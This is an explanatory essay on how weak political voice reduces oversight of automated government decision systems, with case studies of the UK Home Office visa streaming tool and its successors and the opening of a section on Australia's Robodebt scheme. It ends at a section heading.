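# Why automated decisions get less scrutiny when the people affected have little political voice

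## Political voice and how scrutiny of automated decisions begins

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or prioritises official decisions about people. Governments use these systems to sort visa applications, raise debts against people on welfare and pick benefit claimants for fraud checks. The decision subject, meaning the person a decision is about, usually doesn't use the software. A caseworker or their agency does, which makes mistakes harder to notice. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can see when the answer is nonsense, but a caseworker who sees a wrong grade beside a stranger's name has no particular reason to doubt it, and the stranger sees only a letter of refusal.

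Many people subject to automated decisions cannot vote in the country where the decisions are made. Others can vote but have little money and no organisation to speak for them. Officials, legislators and courts may therefore scrutinise an automated decision system less when the people it affects have little political voice. This claim is plausible but hard to test, because there is little evidence of harm when the people harmed stay quiet.

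### Sorting, matching and scoring

A sorting system assigns each incoming application to a grade or queue, which affects how much time a caseworker spends on it and how suspiciously they treat it. The British Home Office's visa streaming tool did this. A human still signs the decision, so the agency can truthfully say that a person decided.

A data-matching system compares two sets of records about the same person, such as the income a claimant reported and the income the tax office has on file, and treats a mismatch as a debt. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example. Matching goes wrong when the two records measure different things, or the same thing over different periods.

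Fraud scoring gives a person a risk score, a number or grade that estimates how likely they are to break a rule. The agency uses the score to choose whom to investigate. The score is not itself a penalty, and the person under investigation may never learn that it existed.

The visa tool and Robodebt ran on rules that people wrote, not on trained models, which derive their own criteria from past cases. Fraud scoring has used both. The person affected is in much the same position either way, because a bad rule repeats itself across every case, as a flaw in a trained model does, and leads to the same letter. A written rule is easier to check, because anyone who obtains it can work through an example by hand, while a fault in a trained model may show up only in statistics over thousands of decisions. If a readable rule can stay wrong for years, there is no obvious reason the same overseers would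 catch a faulty trained model sooner, except that the word "AI" attracts journalists and regulators in a way that a spreadsheet does not.

### Voice, rights, belief and exit

Political voice is the ability to make officials respond, through votes, organisation, publicity, money or legal action. It is different from having a legal right. A refused applicant may have a right of appeal but be unable to pay the fee, have no lawyer, or not know that the right exists. The American political scientists Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, cite Ginsberg and Sanders's remark that even clear, general laws empower only those who know the law and can challenge unjust treatment. Conversely, a foreign engineer may have no right to a visa, but the company waiting to hire that engineer can ring a minister.

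People who have a voice may still not be believed. A claimant may get a hearing from a call centre, a member of parliament or a tribunal and find that nobody accepts the claimant's word over the computer's figure.

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a firm or organisation serves them badly. They can exit, by taking their custom elsewhere, or use voice, by complaining and pressing for change, and loyalty influences which they choose. A benefit claimant cannot go to a competing welfare office. The only way to exit is to give up the claim, which saves the agency money, whereas a firm loses revenue when a customer leaves.

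Agencies will not necessarily ignore claimants who cannot go elsewhere. *Taking voice seriously*, a later response to the literature on Hirschman, argues that leaders should respond to dissatisfied members both when leaving is easy and when it is impossible, and that the trouble arises when leaving is possible but difficult. On this view, limits on leaving push people into collective action. That may be right for residents of a town who share one water company, but it is harder to picture for visa applicants in a hundred countries who have never met.

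In a 1980 essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argued that pushing for a public policy takes time, carries risk and may cost money, and that individuals tend to leave it to others. Hirschman added that some people will take part gladly, because striving for the public good is hard to separate from enjoying it. Hirschman was probably not thinking of participation like contesting a debt notice.

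### Groups that seem to deserve it

Votes and money leave out how the public sees a group, and this is what Schneider and Ingram put in. They start with an elected official weighing a policy. The official thinks about the power of the people it targets (their votes, wealth and readiness to mobilise) and about whether everyone else will approve of treating those people well or badly. Crossing power with public image gives four types of group:

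| Group | Examples | Power and image | What policy tends to bring | Usual contact with agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | the elderly, business, veterans | strong, favourable | more benefits than results justify, few burdens | the agency reaches out |
| Contenders | the rich, big unions | strong, unfavourable | hidden benefits, largely symbolic burdens | attempts to subvert the policy |
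| Dependents | children, mothers, disabled people | weak, favourable | sympathy and too little money | the client must apply |
| Deviants | criminals, drug addicts, gangs | weak, unfavourable | more punishment than results justify | avoidance |

Punishing people who are both weak and disliked carries almost no political risk for an official, because the group cannot retaliate at the polls and the wider public approves. Welfare recipients are weak but not always disliked. Schneider and Ingram observe that the same poor people can be seen as unlucky or as lazy, and that politicians compete over which view prevails. Immigration policy likewise divides foreigners into categories such as refugees, migrant workers, asylum seekers and highly skilled workers. An accusation of fraud turns a welfare claimant from a sympathetic figure into a disliked one.

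The theory suggests that the way policy treats people affects whether they complain. Those who must queue, prove need and accept a stigma come to see their problem as private rather than political, so they wait their turn. Those whom policy treats as bad expect to lose, avoid agencies and often fail to claim benefits that the law allows them. Officials therefore receive few objections and have little reason to change anything. Schneider and Ingram allow, however, that when punishment spreads to large numbers of ordinary people, those people may reject the label and mobilise.

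*Social Construction and Policy Design*, by Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, reviewed 111 empirical applications of Schneider and Ingram's theory from 1993 to 2013. These applications don't by themselves confirm the theory. Schneider and Ingram placed groups into four types as a hypothetical official might see them, and nearly 25 years later Kreitzer and Smith (2018) pointed out in *Reproducible and Replicable* that nobody had systematically sorted politically salient groups into those types. Lieberman raises a more basic objection in *Social Construction (Continued)*, that the account is circular because a group's image explains the policy and the policy explains the image. Ingram and Schneider answer there that they set out to understand this loop, from image to policy to citizens' participation.

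Studies of automated systems risk circular reasoning. If the only evidence that a group lacks voice is that nobody examined the system, then lack of voice can't explain the lack of scrutiny. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of voice, such as the right to vote, income, or whether the group has a representative body, meaning an organisation that complains, sues or takes part in consultations on its behalf.

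### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes three ways a legislator can learn what an agency is doing. The legislator can look directly, ask the agency, or listen to a third party who knows. Looking directly takes time and defeats part of the purpose of delegating the work. The agency may prefer to keep quiet, and the third party may have its own agenda.

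In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrol" oversight from "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, legislators or their staff examine agencies on their own initiative by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor agencies, for instance by giving them access to information and standing to challenge an agency in court. The general terms are routine oversight, which happens on a schedule or by sampling whether or not anyone complains, and complaint-triggered oversight, which starts only when someone complains.

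Magazinnik (2020), in the MIT lecture course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, explains why legislators prefer alarms to patrols. Legislators want re-election, so they seek credit and avoid blame. Patrols take hours on programmes that no constituent has mentioned, and finding a fault there earns little thanks. Responding to an alarm earns a constituent's gratitude, and the complainant has already done the work of finding the problem. Vague statutes also favour alarms, because legislators may not recognise a violation until somebody objects if the law does not spell out what an agency must do. Many scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight, but McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that it was using the form of oversight that suited its members, and that agencies were highly accountable as a result.

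That optimistic conclusion assumes that disaffected interests will "invariably" pull the alarm, as Hall and Miler (2008) summarise the argument. The claim about political voice depends on whether they always do.

Lupia and McCubbins then asked when an alarm is worth listening to. In their model, policies are points on a line from 0 to 1. An agency has proposed a policy o to replace the status quo sq, and the legislator must choose between them. The legislator's payoff from an outcome X is −|X − P|, where P is the legislator's ideal point, so the legislator prefers outcomes closer to P. The alarm-raiser's payoff is −|X − F|, where F is the alarm-raiser's ideal point. The legislator can spend resources to find o's location (a patrol), listen to the alarm-raiser, do both, or do neither. When the legislator knows that the alarm-raiser has no motive to lie, the legislator can treat the report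 as fact. Otherwise the report is doubtful, although under some conditions the legislator can learn even from an alarm-raiser who is probably lying.

When a welfare claimant raises the alarm by saying "I owe nothing", listeners have reason to doubt it, because a claimant who owes the full amount has reason to say the same thing. They presumably doubt it more if they already think of welfare claimants as cheats.

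*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) describes another bias, taken from a model by Prendergast, in which clients complain when an agency refuses them something but keep silent when it gives them too much. On the face of it, this bias should help people subject to automated decisions, since they would complain about wrongful refusals and false debts. It also partly explains fraud scoring, because the agency looks for overpayments that clients don't report. As a result, the agency actively checks its claimants, while its overseers wait for complaints before examining its software.

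### The argument in four premises

McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about the United States Congress. Ministers, ombudsmen, courts and regulators elsewhere do not all face re-election, but they also have more to oversee than they have time for, so the mechanism probably applies to them in some form.

1. Most scrutiny of these systems starts with complaints.
2. Effective complaint takes political resources.
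3. Governments use these systems disproportionately on people who lack those resources.
4. So errors in these systems come to light later and last longer.

Premise 4 is a conclusion, and arithmetic shows how it is supposed to follow. The reporting rate, r, is the share of harmful errors that lead to a recorded complaint or report. If an overseer opens an inquiry after K recorded complaints, about K/r people suffer an error before it opens. With K at 50, that is 500 people at a reporting rate of 10 percent and 5,000 at 1 percent. Routine oversight removes this dependence on the reporting rate, because random checks of files find faults at a pace unrelated to r. Real overseers have no fixed K, and one complaint from a well-connected person can outweigh fifty others, which is premise 2.

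A complaint can lead to an individual remedy, which corrects one person's case and leaves the system unchanged, or to a systemic correction, which changes or withdraws the system. An agency that promptly settles with everyone who objects can keep a faulty system running for a long time, because each settlement leaves one fewer person with a reason to keep fighting.

**Premise 1** would fail if audits, scheduled reviews or internal tests started most inquiries. Existing collections of cases cannot settle this. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system, and sorted the challengers into affected individuals, public-interest groups, professional and labour collectives, and regulators. One of their sources was the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, which they searched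 for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". They kept only cases in which identifiable people made specific demands, so the sample cannot show how often inquiries begin without a challenge. Testing the premise properly would mean starting with a list of systems, contested or not, and finding out what prompted each inquiry.

Such a test could produce surprises. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) concluded that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. How much oversight one finds depends on what one counts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight* (2010) makes clear. Its broad count includes casework, the help that members give to individual constituents, which almost by definition starts with a complaint. Some scrutiny also happens too early for anyone to complain. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026), a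 study of abandoned AI systems, supplemented an incident repository with a survey of practitioners to capture projects that developers dropped before deployment, which a record of complaints would miss.

Premise 2 has suggestive support. An article in Boston Review reports that business interests account for 72 percent of organisations' spending on lobbying in Washington, and organisations advocating for social welfare programmes or the poor for less than 1 percent, though the figures are some years old. Most studies also find governments more responsive to richer citizens than to poorer ones, although the newsletter review *No, capitalist liberal democracies* mentions a fair number that find no gap or a tilt towards lower-income groups. All of this evidence concerns which laws governments pass, not individual complaints such as a claimant phoning about a wrong debt. Direct evidence against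 the premise would be a finding that poor and rich people report errors in decisions about them at the same rate, or that people complaining alone win systemic corrections as often as people with backing.

The link between political voice and scrutiny is harder to test because organizations can speak for people who have little voice of their own. Pi and colleagues found public-interest groups supporting affected individuals and acting on behalf of whole populations, and Schneider and Ingram note that weak, unpopular groups have won much of what they have through the courts. If scrutiny usually begins this way, a person's own resources matter less than whether a representative body takes up the cause.

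**Premise 3** is about where governments use automated systems. Scandals are a poor guide to this, because tax authorities, traffic police and business regulators also automate decisions, about people with lawyers and votes. An inventory of public systems, weighted by the number of decisions each one makes, could show that welfare and immigration are not unusual. Schneider and Ingram's theory suggests otherwise, since they expect officials to trust advantaged groups to regulate themselves and to use coercion on weak ones. Automation could also be concentrated in welfare and visa offices because they handle huge numbers of similar small cases, where it saves the most labour. The premise requires only that this concentration exists, whatever the reason for it.

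Premises 1 and 3 also have to be true of the same systems. Even if most scrutiny in general starts with complaints, the conclusion would fail if auditors concentrated their routine checks on welfare software.

Testing **Premise 4** requires dates: when an error began, when an official first inquired into it, and when it stopped. Equal delays for systems that judge the well-connected would count against the premise, as would long delays with another cause, such as secrecy or technical difficulty. Pi and colleagues mention the British students who forced the government to withdraw an algorithm for grading A-levels, the school-leaving exams, in 2020. Political voice may explain their success, since their parents could vote and they received wide newspaper coverage, but the errors were also easy to see because the students all received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with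 their teachers' predictions. Pi and colleagues list the tangibility of harm and how easily people can attribute it among the factors that shape how such challenges end, along with coalitions and public visibility. A useful comparison would need two systems whose errors were equally easy to see but whose decision subjects differed in political voice.

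## Visa applicants: decisions about people who cannot vote

Foreign visa applicants have about as little political voice as anyone. A nurse in Accra who wants to spend six weeks with a sister in Leeds has no vote in Britain and has probably never met another applicant, and no British minister will lose a seat over a wrong decision in the case. If overseers neglect people without a political voice, that neglect should show in visa decisions.

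The nurse does have allies. The sister may have a vote, and universities, tour operators and employers who want foreigners to come can reach officials easily. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) lists the Foreign Office and the education, tourism and business sectors among those worried about how Britain was reorganising its visa offices. British visa decisions also get some routine oversight from the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, then David Bolt, whose staff inspect the Home Office's work and whose reports go to Parliament.

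### How the streaming tool worked

UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office that decides visa applications, handled about 2.9 million of them in the year to March 2016, over three-quarters of them for visits. In 2015 it began sorting applications with software called the streaming tool. Bolt's report and the earlier *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) together describe the steps in this sorting.

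1. The applicant filled in an online form, paid a fee (£87 for a six-month visit in 2017) and went to a contractor's office to hand over documents, fingerprints and a photograph.
2. A junior official entered the application into the tool, which gave it a grade: green for low risk, amber for medium, red for high.
3. An entry clearance officer read the application and decided it. Amber and red cases called for more scrutiny, which might mean verifying bank statements, phoning the applicant's employer or interviewing a relative in Britain.
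4. An officer who wanted to grant a red application needed a manager's approval. So did one who wanted to refuse a green application without having made extra checks or received bad news about the applicant.

In 2017 the grade came from a series of yes-or-no questions. By 2018 the tool was a database that added up scores for the applicant's nationality, age, travel history and reason for the trip, for local risk profiles covering things like occupation, and for breaches that enforcement officers had recorded among similar people over the past year. When someone in Croydon temporarily deleted a single question, some cases that were normally graded green came out amber.

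The Equality Act 2010 generally forbids officials to treat people worse because of their nationality, but it lets a minister authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities under such an authorisation, and applicants from listed countries automatically got a red grade without being scored. The minister had authorised only a "more rigorous examination", so the tool's legality depended on whether the grade influenced the decision itself or only how much effort officials put into it.

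The grade influenced how much effort officers put into an application. Croydon, which handled visit applications from much of Europe and North Africa, set its officers a daily target that varied with the grade. The minutes in this table assume a working day of seven and a half hours, and the refusal figures are Croydon's for January and February 2017.

| Grade | Target decisions per day | Minutes per decision | Visit applications | Refused |
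|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 35 | 13 | 3,662 | 18.92% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 6,421 | 51.41% |

We would expect a gap this wide if the tool correctly picked out weak applications, but also if officers were influenced by the grade. Settlement visas, for people joining a spouse or other family, are a useful comparison because officers had more time for each decision, with a target of 12 a day, or about 37 minutes each. Over the same two months, Croydon granted 72.22% of its red settlement applications and only 62.5% of its amber ones, so officers there did not follow the grades at all closely. This is weak evidence, though, because those percentages match 13 out of 18 and 5 out of 8, so they may be based on very few applications.

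The inspectors worried about confirmation bias, an officer's unconscious tendency to look for evidence that fits the grade. When the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the grade to justify them. For 81 of the 409 decisions sampled in Croydon and Istanbul, the inspectors could not confirm from the documents on file that the decision was reasonable. Outside general quality sampling, managers had no duty to review a decision that agreed with the grade, so wrongful refusals of red applicants were among the errors least likely to be reviewed.

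Bolt was more reassured about red cases by 2019. In Croydon, Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications, and staff said they were granting 55% of red applications from African visitors. They were also granting 99.5% of the green ones, which made Bolt doubt that officers were judging every green case on its merits. (The UK Human Rights Blog sets 99.5% for green beside 48.59% for red, but the first figure is for African visitors in 2019 and the second for all of Croydon's visit applications in early 2017.)

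### The feedback loop

A nationality could get onto the list by accumulating "adverse events", which included refused visa applications as well as overstaying and illegal working. Critics argued that the tool was therefore partly measuring its own effects.

In a made-up example of how that could happen, nationalities A and B each have 10,000 applicants, of whom 10% are ineligible. Officers check A's applicants closely and catch 80% of the ineligible ones. They check B's applicants lightly and catch 40%.

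| | A (close scrutiny) | B (light scrutiny) |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 800 | 400 |
| Admitted although ineligible | 200 | 600 |
| Refusal rate | 8% | 4% |

Anyone who uses the refusal rate to measure risk will conclude that A is twice as risky as B and keep scrutinising A closely, so next year's figures will show the same pattern. This will happen however A first came under suspicion, even if the cause was a single bad year.

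Even when breaches after arrival are counted, A can have more adverse events than B, although B has let in three times as many ineligible visitors. Suppose all the ineligible visitors break the rules and the authorities detect a share d of the breaches. A then has 800 + 200d adverse events and B has 400 + 600d, so A has 400(1 − d) more. At a detection rate of 25%, A has 850 and B has 550. The totals are equal only if the authorities detect every breach. In Britain, d is unknown. Tuckett (2026) reports in *An inspection of overstayers* that the Home Office cannot reliably estimate how many people overstay and has not published its exit-check data since 2020.

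The example has so far assumed that officers never refuse an eligible person. If tired or suspicious officers wrongly refuse 5% of A's 9,000 eligible applicants and 1% of B's, the refusal rate rises to 12.5% for A and 4.9% for B. Each wrongful refusal that nobody corrects then counts as further evidence against the applicant's compatriots, so it affects how officials treat later applicants as well as harming the person refused.

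It is uncertain whether the real tool got stuck like this. Nobody outside the Home Office knew how heavily it weighted refusals, and nationalities may differ in how many ineligible people apply. Staff also adjusted the tool regularly. An internal review of Indian applications in 2018 found that officers were granting 65% of those graded red and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". Checks like this could break a loop. A better check would be to closely examine a random sample of applications of every grade and compare nationalities using only that sample.

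### Withdrawal without a judgment

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a British charity, brought a judicial review, a court challenge to the lawfulness of an official decision. Foxglove, a legal non-profit that works on technology, represented it. They argued that the tool discriminated by race, in breach of the Equality Act. They also argued that the grades were shaping decisions as well as the level of scrutiny, and that it was irrational to class applicants as risky on the basis that officials had classed similar applicants that way before.

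The government's lawyers replied on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but they denied that the tool was discriminatory. The Home Office stopped using it that week, before any hearing, so no court ruled on the list, the grades or the loop. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The claimants got the systemic correction they wanted, but not a precedent.

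Scrutiny of the tool began with routine oversight rather than a complaint. The Chief Inspector's staff raised confirmation bias in 2017, after an inspection of how two visa offices ran, and worried that the tool might become a "de facto decision-making tool". The Home Office strongly rebutted this and used the tool for three more years, until a lawsuit ended its use. Even Bolt's 2019 visit to Croydon followed up interest from a group of British parliamentarians concerned with Africa.

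Refused applicants did not have to organise, because a representative body in Britain acted instead. Some people who might have protested had given up. Academic and non-profit organisations told Foxglove that they no longer tried to bring colleagues from certain countries to Britain. This is exit in Hirschman's sense, and it leaves no refusal or complaint to count.

### The replacement

The Home Office promised that officials would not take nationality into account during the redesign. The interim method, which Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes, had staff check four things by hand:

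- the applicant had visited Britain or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries, in the past five years;
- the trip would cost no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income;
- the applicant, or whoever was paying, had been in work for two years;
- the stay would last less than a month.

An application that met three of the four criteria was "non-complex" and went to a junior official. The rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. Nationality is not one of the criteria, but the nurse from Accra, travelling abroad for the first time and staying six weeks, fails two of them. Criteria like these tend to sort people by the wealth of their country, even when nobody intends it.

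On 30 October 2021, less than fifteen months after the withdrawal, new guidance reintroduced a ministerially authorised list of nationalities. The following month the Home Office automated part of the sorting with a system it named the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

David Neal, by then Chief Inspector, found that CARS appeared to comply with equality law and to identify complex applications accurately, and that officers were, overall, deciding cases on their merits. His main criticisms were that the Home Office needed to review its risk profiles and equality assessments routinely, that some staff were using unapproved sources of information, and that managers did too little checking. His inspectors visited two offices and sampled 100 applications, all received on one day in November 2022, but did not examine the applicants' perspective.

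Between January 2024 and June 2025, CARS routed 896,185 visit applications, 21.2% of the total, as complex. It compares each applicant with more than 200 risk profiles for visitors. Tuckett explains that these profiles draw mainly on asylum claims by people who had received visas and on refusals for deception, such as submitting false documents.

These data would affect a feedback loop in opposite ways. Refusals for deception probably rise when officers look harder, so these refusals could keep a group under suspicion, as in the example of A and B. Asylum claims after a visa can come only from people whom officials let in, so close scrutiny that keeps likely claimants out will lower their group's count, and suspicion should ease. The Home Office has not published the weights that determine which effect is stronger.

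In the foreword to Tuckett's report, Bolt, who was Chief Inspector again in 2025 and led the inspection, points out that the profiles "remain secret" and calls it "inevitable" that some people will mistrust the system while they do. The Home Office says that CARS only routes applications and does not decide them. Bolt accepts that officials must avoid helping people to get round legitimate controls, but thinks more openness would help, because routing affects how much scrutiny an application gets. Inspectors did see the profiles, each with a written justification and an equality assessment. Scheduled inspections therefore allow some oversight, but applicants cannot complain about a profile they do not know exists.

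### What a refused applicant can do

Relatives visiting family in Britain had a full right of appeal until the government abolished it in 2013, when the Home Office was handling 40,000 to 50,000 of these appeals a year. *Family Visits Inspection* (2015) gives the expected saving as £107 million over ten years, or about £210 to £270 per appeal.

The Immigration Act 2014 then cut the kinds of immigration decision that carried a right of appeal from 17 to four. It replaced many of the lost appeals with administrative review, in which a different Home Office official checks the decision for errors. Visitors did not get this either. ILPA's *Information sheet Immigration Act 2014 Admin Review* (2015), a public briefing from a British association of immigration lawyers, told refused visitors to make a fresh application that dealt with the reasons for refusal. Officials later extended review to certain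 visit refusals, but the 36 routes listed in *Immigration Rules Appendix Administrative Review* in January 2026 do not include the visitor route. The list does cover seasonal workers, skilled workers and students, including people coming for a short English course.

An ordinary visit visa refusal therefore has no administrative review at all. Officials refused 553,632 visit applications in the year to June 2025, about one in five. The nurse from Accra could do one of three things:

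- apply again and pay again, with the earlier refusal on record;
- appeal on human rights grounds, if the refusal interferes with family life;
- seek judicial review, which in practice means finding a British lawyer.

The human rights appeal is narrow. OTS Solicitors' *Can You Appeal a UK Visitor Visa Refusal on Human Rights Grounds?* describes a 2026 Court of Appeal case between a mother and the Home Office's visa officer. The court accepted that the officer had refused a human rights claim, but the applicant still lost because the law protects family life between a parent and an adult child only where there is some unusual dependency. A nurse who misses a sister but has no such dependency would presumably lose too.

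People on the listed routes pay £80 for a review and must apply within 28 days of the refusal. The Home Office originally promised an answer within 28 days too. *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that overseas cases decided in June 2025 took 207 days on average, and that about 90% of the review unit's decisions since 2021 have taken longer than 28 days. A student who wins after seven months has usually missed the start of the course. Reviewers mostly look only at the evidence the first officer had, which does little to help applicants whom that officer did not believe. If the reviewer finds a mistake in an overseas case, the file goes back to the office that made it, and sometimes to the same person.

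Caseload and staffing explain much of the pattern of delays, though the applicants' lack of voice may explain why nobody fixed the staffing. Bolt, who led this inspection too, concluded that the review system had sunk "to the bottom of the pile" when Home Office teams competed for resources. The longest waits, 836 days on average, fell on applicants to the EU Settlement Scheme, for European citizens already living in Britain, even though an international treaty protected them and reviewers could consider their new evidence. Border Force, which reviews a few hundred decisions a year with a team of three, answered about 96% within 28 days.

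The Home Office learns from successful reviews, but not always in ways that help applicants. Between January 2024 and June 2025, reviewers overturned 4,229 visa refusals, including 391 for short-term English students. Managers said that a very high percentage of those students went on to claim asylum, and their team worked with the reviewers to make refusals "more robust".

The Home Office supplied little data on ordinary complaints. In 2018 and 2019 Bolt's inspectors asked for complaint figures by office, country, visa type and outcome. They received five quarters of figures by region, with no outcomes, from a survey database that officials admitted was not fully accurate. Fees may also have deterred complaints, as the Home Office began charging overseas applicants £5.48 per email enquiry in 2017–18. Its contact centre logged 648,061 emails the year before, but only 7,649 in the ten months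 after a new contractor took over in June 2017. Some enquirers switched to a web portal, which received about 71,000 messages, but nobody explained the rest of the fall.

### Enforcement software inside Britain

The Home Office also uses software on migrants already in the country. Its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) applies fixed rules to the records of people liable to removal, and recommends whom caseworkers should consider for detention, removal, loss of services or voluntary departure. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from the campaign group Privacy International, which spent a year making freedom of information requests and had to complain to the data regulator before it got an answer. The Home Office still withheld details, saying that migrants would "game" the system.

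Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* reports that the Home Office did not tell people it was using IPIC on them. Caseworkers must write a justification to reject a recommendation but not to accept one, and they have less time to change their decision after accepting. The streaming tool also made agreeing with the software less work than disagreeing, since caseworkers had to ask a manager to grant an application rated red.

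On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to order the Home Office to stop using IPIC and a second tool that helps to decide how long migrants on bail wear a GPS ankle tag. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that the processing is opaque, lacks a clear legal basis and leaves too little to human judgment. In May 2026 Privacy International's page about the complaint still recorded no outcome. The ICO receives nearly 40,000 complaints a year and issued two fines in the latest year, according to Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026), though Privacy International is asking for an order, not a fine. Privacy International had won before, when the ICO and two courts ruled against the Home Office over GPS tagging.

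Being in the country makes it easier to challenge an automated system. Solicitors acting for migrants in Britain supplied some of the documents behind the complaint about IPIC, whereas people refused a visitor visa abroad seldom have a British solicitor. But migrants could not have complained about IPIC themselves without knowing that the Home Office was using it on them.

### What a state owes people outside it

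This section has so far assumed that applicants' lack of voice is a problem. Someone could reply that it simply follows from having borders, since British voters choose British visa rules and foreigners have governments of their own. Political theorists have argued over this for some time.

In a 2007 article, the political theorist Robert Goodin defended the all-affected principle, which holds that democracy is valuable because people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Citizenship is only a rough guide to whose interests are at stake. A visa refusal plainly affects the applicant's interests, so under this principle the applicant should have a say. The principle is hard to limit, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide and also on what they might have decided instead. Goodin therefore concluded that it must cover everyone a decision could possibly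 affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He took this as a reason to rethink the powers of states, though many readers take it as a reason to reject the principle.

Arash Abizadeh's all-subjected principle, from a 2008 article, is narrower, because it concerns force and not interests in general:

1. Coercion by a state invades a person's autonomy, so the state must justify it to everyone whom it coerces.
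2. In a democracy, justifying power to people means letting them take part in deciding how officials use it.
3. Border controls coerce foreigners, through guards, detention and removal, and through the threat of them.
4. So foreigners must have a part in deciding the rules of the border.

Abizadeh denies that a state may decide its border controls alone. This does not imply open borders, because citizens and foreigners could jointly agree on strict controls.

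David Miller replied in 2010 by disputing the third premise. He argued that coercion forces people to do a particular thing, whereas a border only prevents them from doing one thing and leaves their other options open. A restaurant that turns someone away, for example, has not forced that person to eat anywhere. On his view, prevention needs some justification, but not a democratic vote by the people it stops. Abizadeh answered that a threat of force subjects people to someone else's will, however many other options they have.

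The disagreement is over whether coercion depends on the options people have left or on the threat itself. Miller's position seems strongest for a tourist, who can go to Portugal instead. It is weaker for someone whose spouse lives in Britain, because going to another country would not reunite them. It does not apply to IPIC, since detaining people and putting them on a plane is coercion by any definition.

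Most of this dispute does not affect the weaker claim that officials should not use power arbitrarily over anyone, citizen or not. People can show that a decision about them was arbitrary only if they know the reasons for it and can respond to someone who has not already made up their mind. So a state owes applicants reasons and a hearing, even if it owes them no vote. Miller accepts part of this in a 2016 book, arguing that a state must give relevant reasons to those it turns away.

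The objections to the weaker claim are practical. Hearings cost money, and full explanations would help dishonest applicants adjust their stories. But if a hearing cost as much as a family appeal used to, it would come to two or three times the £87 fee, and only applicants who asked for one would get it. Keeping the profiles secret is easier to defend if an independent person checks the result. A refused visitor now gets a letter with the officer's reasons, but the letter need not mention the profile that determined how closely the officer looked at the application. Short of going to court, the visitor can respond only by applying again.

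## Robodebt: complaints that were upheld but changed nothing

Australians on welfare were far better placed to complain than the nurse from Accra. They and their relatives could vote, and they could challenge a debt for free at an independent tribunal, where hundreds won. Yet the scheme that produced the debts, which the press nicknamed Robodebt, ran from July 2015 until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that one of the debts was invalid.

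Oversight that relies on complaints can fail because nobody complains, but by the spring of 2017 claimants, welfare groups, journalists, government staff and tribunal members had all objected to Robodebt. Officials knew what the objections were.

Much of the story came out only in 2022 and 2023, when Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led a royal commission into the scheme, Australia's highest form of public inquiry. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023) has released a summary of the commission's report, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces long passages from the report itself.

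### How averaging made a false debt

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which claimants report to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. Employers report one total to the tax office for a year or a period of employment. For years officials had compared the two records and treated a mismatch as a reason to look into a case. Under Robodebt, if the claimant did not explain the mismatch, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit as though the person had earned that much in each one.

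Take someone who earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and lives on benefit from January to June with no earnings. The year's total is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which comes to $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rules had a similar shape but were more complicated.)

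| | Real income per fortnight | Benefit paid | Averaged income | Benefit due on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December | $2,000 | none claimed | $1,000 | $150 |
| January to June | $0 | $600 | $1,000 | $150 |

On the averaged figures, Centrelink overpaid this person by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or $5,850. The scheme added a 10% "recovery fee", which makes $6,435. The person owes nothing. (The average also implies that the person could have claimed $150 a fortnight while working, but nobody at Centrelink was sending out cheques for that.)

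A second person might earn a steady $1,000 a fortnight all year and hide it while claiming the full benefit from January to June. The employer's total would again be $26,000, but this person would really owe $5,850. The honest and dishonest claimants have the same annual total, so averaging assigns a debt to both.

If the employer had told the tax office that the job ended in December, the software could have averaged over the right six months and found no debt. But employers did not always give accurate dates, and even accurate dates do not help a casual worker whose shifts change from week to week. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, notes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed to averaging errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

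Officials knew roughly how often averaging went wrong. In 2014 the human services department, which ran Centrelink, compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand and found that just over 95% differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but a method that was wrong so often was a poor basis for demanding payment.

### Proving that you owe nothing

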